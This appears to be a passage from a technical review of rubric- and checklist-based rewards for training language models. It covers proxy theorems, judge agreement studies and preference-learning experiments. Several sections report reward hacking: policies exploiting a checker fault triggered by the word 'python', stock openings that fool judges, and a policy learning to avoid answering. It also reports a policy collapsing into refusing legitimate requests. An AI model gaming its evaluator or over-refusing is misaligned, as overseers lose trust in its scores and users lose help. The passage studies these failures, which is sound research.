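Adding criteria until nothing is missing may not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade attributes off at the wrong rate. Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded and some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less, then some proxy of this kind drives true utility down to η or less.

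In the four-attribute case, the state with A at 10 and everything else at zero lies on the frontier but has a true utility of only 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore lead to a worse outcome than one that omits C and D. An ordinary weighted sum can do this too, since weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 lead to a true utility of 12.8. Smaller errors in the weights cause little loss. If the four attributes really matter equally, the four hand-set weights of Gunjal and colleagues still reach 18.8 out of a possible 20.

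Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Their result still helps compare the two designs. A judge giving an overall score can respond to every quality of an answer but never has to state how it weighs them, so overall scores are more vulnerable to bad trade-offs and less vulnerable to omissions than checklists are.

### Changing the named attributes

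Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a designer who can name only J attributes at a time might avoid the decline. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true utility it adds per unit of cost:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial c/\partial s_i}$$

At the start of the four-attribute case, this is 0.25 for A and B and 0.07 for C and D. By Theorem 3, if the proxy names the J most sensitive attributes and values them as true utility would with the others held at their current levels, then near the current state any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. A move is efficient if it lowers unnamed attributes only as much as is needed to raise named ones. Without this assumption, the optimiser might destroy much of the diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

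Proposition 4 turns the local result into a procedure in which the designer regularly works out which attributes are now the most sensitive and names those. If utility is concave and cost is convex, true utility is guaranteed to rise as long as the optimiser moves slowly enough to stay in the safe neighbourhood between reviews. In the example, the designer would reward A and B until all four attributes reach 5, where the sensitivities are equal and no further gain is possible. If the next review came only when A and B had reached 6.78, all the benefit would already have been lost.

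Neth doubts that anyone could follow this procedure, because it requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity. A designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth suggests a weaker rule, which is to stop when true utility starts to fall and then write a better proxy. For a language model, a reference judge could detect this fall, but only if its scores reflect the qualities that the rubric omits. Experiments that revise the criteria during training test practical versions of this rule.

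### Paying for the work that can be measured

Economists studied a similar problem much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Their central result supports the critics' reasoning, since it shows that the harder one activity is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other activity that competes with it for the worker's time.

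Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures exactly, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate for test results is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ measures how quickly effort on thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. When the two compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than the value of the basic skills, and may even be negative. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

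In their most extreme case, a builder remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If the builder can shift effort freely between the two, even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all of it into finishing on time. The best contract is a fixed wage, which works because the builder will do a certain amount of good work without any bonus, much as a policy can already write passable answers before reinforcement learning begins.

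The result suggests that training should optimise less hard for a rubric's score when the rubric omits important qualities. Halving every reward has no effect under GRPO, so this would require a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model or training for less time.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the economic model to AI training. The agent has a fixed budget of effort and behaves as if a share λ of its objective came from the evaluation and the rest from what people actually want. Unmeasured qualities keep a weight of 1 − λ, so they get less effort than they should but aren't necessarily abandoned. The four-attribute case fits this model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ at 0.5 and equal weights, A and B each end at 6.3, and C and D each end at 3.2. True utility is then 19.0, compared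 with 14.1 when only the proxy counts.

Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score is the worst kind of evaluation because it compresses every quality into one dimension of feedback. But GRPO also receives a rubric's verdicts as one number, so this argument doesn't separate the two designs under GRPO. In Wang and Huang's own model, a quality is neglected when the score doesn't change with it, and one number can change with many qualities.

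The results of an experiment with learned reward models are closer to the milder version of the theory than to Theorem 1. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies for 600 steps and estimated true quality with two larger reward models. True quality stopped improving but did not collapse, and between 41% and 66% of the final gain on the proxy was not matched by a gain in true quality. They attribute the plateau to the penalty for drifting. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, true quality fell slightly after its peak.

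The averages hid a sharper drop in correctness, which neither proxy rewarded much. One proxy favoured displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. A Llama policy trained on that proxy left 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Both proxies gave overall scores, so an evaluation without a list can neglect a quality as much as one with a list.

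### Does an answer have a fixed budget?

The assumption of scarce resources partly fits language models. If an answer is limited to 200 words, a sentence about painkillers takes up space that could have gone to one about blood thinners. A policy that reasons before answering also has a limited number of tokens for checking its facts. Without a length limit, the policy can add a sentence for every criterion without deleting anything, and the answer loses brevity, which the list does not name.

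Other qualities improve together. A policy that learns to recognise a brain injury may get better both at naming the warning signs, which the rubric rewards, and at asking about blood thinners, which it doesn't. Forgetting about blood thinners wouldn't help the policy name the warning signs, so the exchange that Theorem 1's proof relies on isn't available. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the neglect of unmeasured qualities, but they expect some neglect to remain wherever the link is imperfect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this is the case where C₁₂ is negative and strong incentives are a good idea.

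A policy may also start well short of its limits. If C and D began at 3 in the four-attribute case, A and B could each rise from 2 to 6.4 without lowering C or D, and true utility would rise from 10 to 18.8. Even the final state, at 14.1, would be better than the first. Experimenters can investigate which of these situations is typical of rubric training by scoring trained policies on qualities that the rubric leaves out.

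### Many small openings or one large one

Judges make mistakes, and scoring with a list changes how much room those mistakes leave for reward hacking. In a hypothetical example, an answer that deserves no credit is scored either by ten independent checks or by a single pass/fail verdict on the whole answer. Each check, like the single verdict, wrongly passes the answer 5% of the time.

| | Ten checks | One overall verdict |
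|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong pass | 40% | 5% |
| Reward won by one wrong pass | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of winning the full reward | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Average unearned reward | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The list can be exploited in more ways, but each exploit gains only a tenth of the reward. A judge using a ten-point scale falls in between, since a trick might gain only a few points.

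These averages describe answers written without regard to the judge's weaknesses. A judge can have a 5% error rate because it passes one bad answer in twenty at random, or because it always passes one kind of bad answer, such as those that open with a confident diagnosis, and that kind makes up one bad answer in twenty. An audit would find 5% in both cases. Under training, the random errors stay near 5%, because the bad answers that pass have nothing in common for the policy to learn. In the second case, the judge rewards the confident opening every time, so the policy uses it more often, and the error rate on its bad answers climbs towards 100%.

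*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for evaluating robots, makes the same distinction. Errors average out over candidates produced without access to the score, but when an optimiser searches for high scores, a single rare region of wrong scores can ruin the reward. Cross and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. However small the permitted error and however rarely a proxy may exceed it, some proxy within those limits is highest at the worst possible state.

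Experimental results are consistent with these models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic tasks using a checker with deliberate faults. When the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a checker without faults. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause a comparable drop. The harm depended on how much reward the policy got from exploiting the fault and how often it did so by chance at the start of training.

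A list of ten criteria therefore helps most when each criterion has a different weakness, because the policy must then exploit all ten weaknesses to get the full reward without earning it. But when the scores are added together, each exploit raises the reward, so the policy can learn them one at a time. When all the other answers in a group tie, GRPO reinforces an unearned gain of 0.1 as strongly as an unearned gain of 1.0.

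One trick may also work on many criteria, especially if the same judge checks them all. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openings that introduce reasoning led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. Such openings contain nothing specific to the question, so the same few words might pass all ten checks.

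## Agreement studies: how consistently judges score yes/no items and overall scales

The benefit of averaging a checklist's items depends on how often judges err, and on which questions. Researchers can measure these errors by having people or models score a fixed set of answers, without training a model on the scores. Agreement between raters is how often different raters give the same verdict. Self-consistency is how often one rater repeats its own verdict. Validity is whether the verdict reflects the quality people care about, and high agreement and self-consistency don't guarantee it.

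Suppose the headache rubric had a criterion "mentions going to hospital", and two doctors applied it to ten answers. Four answers say to go to hospital if vomiting starts, two say there is no need to go, and four don't mention hospital. Both doctors pass the six answers that mention it, and do so again a week later. They agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier scores, but they have passed two answers that could keep someone with a brain injury at home.

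*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test of prescribing advice for kidney disease, acknowledges this limit. Its principal investigator wrote the cases, the criteria and the correct labels, and the second rater worked from those labels. Agreement between the two shows that a second person can apply the rubric in the same way, but not that the rubric is right.

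Raw percentages also flatter any check that nearly every answer passes. Many studies therefore report a kappa, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters of 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions gave identical scores 98.2% of the time on two clinical rubrics. But κ was only 0.49, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to 1, because nearly all the answers received the same score.

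### Replacing grades with yes/no items

The usual argument for yes/no items is that raters struggle to tell a 3 from a 4. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of work in health care, lists this among the problems researchers reported and advises breaking broad concepts into specific items. According to Chen and colleagues, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) significantly improved agreement between raters by splitting graded scales into precise yes/no items and keeping only those relevant to each query. The filter spares raters from guessing at items that don't apply. HealthBench also uses yes/no criteria, on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues cite a different benefit in essay marking, where Favero and colleagues (2026) made marks more useful for diagnosis by scoring traits such as organisation and quality of argument separately.

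A model can mark simple checklist items about as people do. For *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing dialogue, seven people marked 600 items as completed or failed without seeing the model's verdicts. The model matched the human majority on 558 (93%), and agreement among the seven people was κ = 0.73. If the majority is right, the model errs on 7% of items. At that rate, matching the ten-point judge in the earlier example would take six items with independent errors instead of eight.

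Some of the gain in agreement from yes/no scoring comes from having fewer categories rather than from more accurate judging. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a person and a model graded a language model's answers on five levels, and their agreement was κ = 0.42. Merging the same ratings into two categories raised κ to 0.76 because disagreements within each merged category no longer counted.

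In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of removing a middle grade. Their benchmark has 3,808 tasks in which a model plans a series of calls to software tools. Six judges gave plans from five models a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects, such as choosing the right tools and ordering the calls correctly. A program scored the same aspects by comparing each plan with a verified one. In the two pairs of judges that Verma and colleagues examined most closely, about 95% and 97% of disagreements involved a 0.5.

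Converting every 0.5 into a 0 or a 1 raised the judges' agreement with the program from 82–88% to 90–97%. It also changed the judges' ranking. GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth to first, QwQ-32B fell from first to joint fourth, and the correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.03. Verma and colleagues conclude that the middle grade carries information and recommend keeping it.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. They converted each 0.5 to whichever side the program favoured, so every hedge counted as correct, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would have come first. The two judges that led the new ranking gave a 0.5 in 27% and 28% of verdicts, compared with 12% to 19% for the others. The result shows that hedging can distort a comparison after the fact. Finding out how the judges would have ranked if the prompt had asked for yes or no would require new verdicts.

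One judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the program 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points more often with separate instructions for the four aspects than with a one-sentence instruction. When QwQ-32B graded a weaker model's plans, separate instructions raised its agreement with the program by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the one-sentence instruction did slightly better on hard tasks.

### How many points a scale should have

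*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which human raters tended to score machine-written text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly, and it falls if they differ in level or in order.

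This is weak evidence for coarse grading. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, and the comparison included no yes/no scale. The 0–5 scale led the 0–100 scale by 0.013 and ranked first on only four of the six benchmarks.

Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and models was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.517 for open-ended answers from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Developers most need a judge for open-ended answers like these. The students' average scores on the MT-Bench answers were reliable (0.899), while the models' were much less so (0.632). People therefore shared a view of what makes a good answer, which the models only partly matched. Individual models were also less consistent across the three scales on MT-Bench (0.740 on average) than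 on moral choices (0.958).

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a somewhat different ordering of the scales when ten newer models rated about a thousand sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Converted to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the 0–1 (with decimals) and 0–100 scales and 0.55 for the two coarser scales. The two experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from changing only the number of points on a scale.

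Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked the judges for yes/no verdicts on 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in view. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. But for 553 of those answers, the reference label was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups had given, so a mistake they all shared would count as correct.

Judges with similar accuracy also differed widely in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that wrongly pass an answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points. This matters when the judgments serve as a reward, because a wrong pass reinforces a bad answer, while a wrong fail withholds credit from a good one.

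### Which qualities survive being split up

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-answer and sentence-level ratings of the same answers. It used 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, three per answer. Half the time they rated the answer as a whole, and half the time they rated up to six of its sentences one by one. Both methods used five-point scales, which the researchers later merged into fewer grades. For sentence-level ratings, the first κ below uses three grades per sentence, and the second uses a single yes/no verdict on the answer, combined from its sentence ratings.

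| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.27 |

The correctness figures overstate how well the raters agreed. This version of κ assumes that raters guessing at random would use every category equally often, but the sentence-level ratings for correctness averaged about 0.97 out of 1. Two raters who each passed 97% of answers at random would agree 94% of the time and get a κ of 0.88, so the table alone doesn't show that the physicians caught the same mistakes.

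The ratings of the physicians' own answers are more persuasive. Their correctness averaged 0.78 when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when raters judged individual sentences. These answers were the shortest of the three kinds, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for substance. Rating by sentence took almost twice as long, 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, but rating three sentences gave much the same results as rating six.

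Physicians agreed poorly on relevance when rating individual sentences, because a sentence's relevance depends on the question and the surrounding text. For example, a sentence on choosing a painkiller may be useful after a warning about brain injury but distracting without one. Sentence-level rating improved the physicians' agreement on correctness, but this gain did not reliably extend to a model. When GPT-4o followed the sentence-level instructions and the researchers reduced its ratings to yes/no, its agreement with the physicians fell on all three qualities.

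A bad checklist item can also make a judge worse. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge model, agreed less with people when it used a checklist. In one case, the task was only to name the programming language of a line of code, but the checklist asked whether the answer identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C.

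Omissions are harder to detect, because no sentence in the answer contains the missing information. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported, partly supported or did not support the candidate. Accurate but incomplete answers counted as partly supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, judges that broke the candidate into claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than judges that assessed it as a whole. GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the incomplete answers when it worked claim by claim.

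Splitting the reference instead, and checking whether the candidate covered each part, reversed the result. GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the incomplete answers, and all three judges that used this method were more accurate than when they judged whole answers, by 12.5 to 21 points. On common misconceptions, where the fault was a false statement rather than an omission, checking the candidate's claims worked at least as well as judging the whole answer. Zhang built the incomplete answers by keeping half of each reference, which suits a part-by-part check unusually well. On 60 answers that the author labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, checking the candidate's claims did slightly better than judging the whole answer.

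A prompt-specific rubric works like the list of reference parts. A judge can use an item such as "names the warning signs that need emergency care" to catch missing content, but can't use "states nothing false" that way. Correct facts and the presence of named content therefore split well into yes/no checks. Yes/no scoring loses information about relevance, about completeness unless somebody has listed in advance what a complete answer contains, and about partial success if a single item has to cover it.

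### When agreement improves but the ranking doesn't

Some yes/no items ask about things that are a matter of degree. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a 21-item checklist for reporting quality to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress that human experts had already marked. One item asked whether a paper plotted the average trajectories for each statistical model it tested. The language models tended to answer yes if they found one plot, while the experts wanted all of them, and the two groups agreed on this item only about 10% of the time.

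The researchers then split items that mixed partial with complete reporting, replaced vague terms with observable ones, and dropped four problematic items. Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same papers. Clearer wording probably explains much of the increase, but dropping contentious items also raises agreement, even if those items covered something important.

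For a training reward, how a checklist ranks answers matters more than the share of verdicts that match, since GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. After the revision, four of the five models ranked the papers more as the experts did. GPT-5 mini's κ with the experts rose from 0.52 to 0.73, the highest of the five, but the correlation between its ranking and theirs fell from 0.63 to 0.41. This can happen because agreement on an item that nearly every paper passes raises the match rate without helping to rank the papers, while a few errors on the items that separate them can change the order.

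Judges can also agree because they fall back on the same default score. In *AgentJudgeBench*, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time when they saw the verified plan and 92.6% when they didn't. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to judges defaulting to full marks, which their instructions told them to do unless they saw a clear fault. Without the verified plan, the judges matched the program on only 70.6% of scores for the weakest model's plans on hard tasks. Changing the default score to 0.5 raised that to 76.2%.

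In all these studies, the answers came from people or models that weren't learning from the judge's scores, so high agreement doesn't rule out errors the judges share that a policy in training could exploit.

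## Preference-learning experiments: reward models and preference pairs built from criteria

A judge's verdicts affect a policy once developers turn them into training data. In preference learning, that data consists of choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can use criteria in this process by giving the reward model a separate output for each quality, by showing it a rubric before it chooses, or by using checklist scores to decide which answer in a pair is labeled as better.

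### What a single number leaves out

On some Reddit forums, the top-voted comment is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites this difference as a reason to record why an answer won. A reward model trained on votes from both sites has data on which answers won or lost, but not on whether the winners were chosen for humor or correctness.

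Raters who weigh the same qualities differently make this worse. Suppose Ana and Ben compare answers to the headache question using two criteria, whether the answer is complete and whether it is short. Ana gives 3 points for completeness and 1 for shortness, while Ben gives 1 for completeness and 3 for shortness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose as follows.

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Pooled | Gap in fitted score |
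|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but long beats short but incomplete | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| Complete and short beats complete but long | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.7 |
| Complete and short beats short but incomplete | 95% | 73% | 84% | 1.7 |

The single score rises with both qualities. But the two strong preferences in the first row cancel out, so the result looks the same as if both raters had tossed a coin. If 60% of raters were like Ana and 40% like Ben, the complete answer would win 58% of the time, which would look like a weak preference even though every rater has a strong one.

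Recording the criteria doesn't break the tie by itself. A checklist with equal weights also gives each of those two answers one point out of two, and weights learned from the pooled choices come out equal. But the recorded verdicts on each criterion explain the split. A developer who knows who made each choice can fit separate weights for Ana and Ben, or decide openly that completeness matters more for medical questions.

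A reward model can also represent disagreement without using criteria. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for one answer. In one example, 100 scores drawn from the model formed several separate clusters, while ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, gave the same score every time. A single example can't show that the clusters match real groups of people, and the scores don't show what the groups disagree about.

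RM-Bench tests how much a reward model's score depends on style rather than substance. It pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the better answer has the more attractive style in easy pairs but the less attractive style in hard pairs. The Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained picked the better answer in 89.2% of easy pairs but only 64.2% of hard ones.

### One output per attribute

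The oldest of the three approaches keeps the ordinary reward model but replaces its single output with K outputs, one for each fixed attribute. People or a model first rate answers on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, usually on a graded scale. Training then minimises the squared gap between the ratings and the outputs R₁ to R_K. Finally, a set of weights turns the outputs into one reward:

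$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\,R_k(x,y)$$

The weights can be equal, or a small network can learn them from preference pairs. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which uses learned weights. Its developers first fitted the attribute outputs, then trained only the weighting layer with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, compared the single-output and attribute designs with a hybrid that produces both kinds of output from one shared network. They used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on 40,000 preference pairs chose correctly 64.2% of the time. A model trained only on attribute ratings of 20,000 answers reached 55.8% when its outputs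 were simply averaged. The hybrid reached 65.4% with the average of its attribute outputs and 71.0% with its preference output.

The attribute model's poor result may reflect its smaller dataset. The hybrid's result is more informative, because its best reward still came from a single output. The attribute ratings helped by improving the network that all the outputs share, and scoring an answer took no extra computation.

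Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a comparison on the same data, because the hybrid's attribute ratings covered only answers already in the preference data. The hybrid had extra labels but no extra text. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 answers and scored the picks with a larger reward model. The hybrid's picks scored higher than the single-output model's. But averaging a single-output model with a separately trained attribute model gave worse picks than the single-output model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

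How a reward model's outputs are arranged also seems to matter. *Pragma-VL* (2026) tested three reward-model designs for models that handle images, where the reward had to balance safety and helpfulness. A policy trained with the single-output design fell far below its starting scores and gave stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. A design that first predicted the attributes and then converted them into one score brought only marginal gains. *Pragma-VL* describes the single-output case as a failure to learn a meaningful reward, so poor fitting may have contributed as much to the collapse as the missing attributes did.

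### Naming the criterion before judging

An attribute model can score only the qualities its designers fixed in advance, but a reward model that takes the criterion as text can score any quality a user names. To train one, Wang and colleagues used written comments from more than 7,000 people on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model extracted principles from the comments, such as "clarity: yes", and the words that supported each one. The researchers dropped the 13.8% of verdicts that were partial and kept a principle only if every other person who had commented on that answer raised something similar. These filters cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000.

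They then trained Llama-3.3-70B to judge, yes or no, whether an answer meets a given principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so it is continuous even though the verdict is binary. The Bradley-Terry baseline was trained on the same prompts and answers. Every model in the table below scores an answer in a single step, and the figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise the factually or logically correct answer.

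| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one principle, "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested only on accuracy | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on one chosen per category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

Asking only about accuracy removed most of the bias toward attractive style. On the easy pairs, where the right answer also has the more attractive style, the Bradley-Terry model still scored higher, at 89.2% compared with 85.5% for the model in the last row.

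The last row overstates the benefit of naming criteria, because the researchers chose the principle for each category of test question. On RM-Bench's safety questions, they used "safety compliance" when the right response was to refuse and instruction-following when it was to help, which reveals part of the answer. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", an odd choice unless they picked principles based on the test results. The row that uses accuracy as the principle for every question is the fairer comparison, and it shows a lead over Bradley-Terry of 3.4 points on one test and 2.0 on the other.

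### Reward models that write their own rubric

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric of criteria for each prompt. To build the training data, they showed a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and asked for criteria that explained the difference. These included "hard rules", which come from explicit requests in the prompt, and broader "principles" such as sound reasoning. The same language model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discarded the rubric if the model picked the rejected answer. They used the remaining examples to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to choose between two answers using the rubric.

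This pair of models, called Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% across ten sets of test pairs. RM-R1, which also writes criteria before judging, was the best of the 7-billion-parameter judges in the comparison and averaged 61.7%. Untrained Qwen3-8B, which wrote and applied its own rubrics, averaged 57.7%. In one case, a prompt asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs, and two other reward models preferred a longer answer that broke the limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and chose the answer that met it.

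The benefit of rubrics varies by test. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's average accuracy rose from 64.9% without a rubric to 71.3% with rubrics written by GPT-4.1-Mini. Nearly half of that gain came from one test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, introduced Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge in turns. The writer earns a reward when the judge reads its rubric and picks the answer that the preference data favours. The judge earns a reward for making that choice and for addressing every criterion. With the same base model and data from *OpenRubrics*, the average rose from 70.1% to 74.8%. Training the writer before the judge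 in each round gave 72.4%, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy signal.

Both methods select criteria that predict raters' choices, whether or not those criteria were the raters' reasons. If raters favour long answers, a criterion such as "gives thorough detail" will predict their choices well, and the selected criteria will include the bias towards length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the preference data.

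Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that poor rubrics made judges less accurate than having no rubric. They took 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench, had two 8-billion-parameter models each write five rubrics per pair, and asked GPT-5 to rate the rubrics. A judge based on Tulu3 chose correctly 50.3% of the time without a rubric, 58.5% with good rubrics and 39.6% with poor ones. For a judge based on Qwen3, the figures were 61.0%, 74.7% and 49.3%.

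The size of the gap partly reflects how GPT-5 rated the rubrics. It considered how well each rubric distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, among other standards, so the "good" group favours rubrics that point to the right answer. A rubric picked at random made little difference, lowering Tulu3's accuracy by 2.0 points and raising Qwen3's by 1.4.

*C2* trains the judge to ignore misleading rubrics. For each preference pair, the base model writes sixteen rubrics, and the method measures how each one changes the judge's margin:

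$$m(r) = \log P(\text{correct choice} \mid r) - \log P(\text{wrong choice} \mid r)$$

A rubric counts as helpful if it makes this margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller than it was without one. The writer learns to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one. The judge learns to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing, and it judges the pair again without any rubric it labels misleading. When Kawabata and Sugawara changed the mix from 90% good rubrics to 90% poor ones, the score of the Qwen3 judge without this training fell from 73% to 52%, while the *C2* judge's score fell from 76% to 70%.

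### Choosing preference pairs with a checklist

Developers can also use a checklist to label pairs and then train the policy on the pairs directly, without fitting a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

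Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers, and β controls how far the policy may drift from π_ref. The loss pushes the policy to make the chosen answer more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. It doesn't depend on the size of the gap in checklist scores, so pairs with a small gap count as much as pairs with a large one unless the developer filters the pairs.

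In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Small models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B listed the ways an answer could fail and turned these into weighted yes/no questions. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added the same question to every checklist asking whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone.

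The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The items were yes/no questions, but the 72B model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the method averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, the program's result also counted. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and labelled the answer with the higher weighted average as chosen.

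In their most useful control, they gave the same 72B judge nearly the same instructions but no checklist, and again averaged 25 scores. The table includes this control and later results from Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who trained the same policy with DPO. IFEval and InFoBench measure how well answers meet explicit requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval column is corrected for length.

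| Source of the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge and programs, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork, a single-output reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 42.5 |

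The checklist beat the same judge's overall score on all four tests, and one example suggests why. The judge's overall score was 100 for both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages, while its checklist scores were 95.2 and 0.

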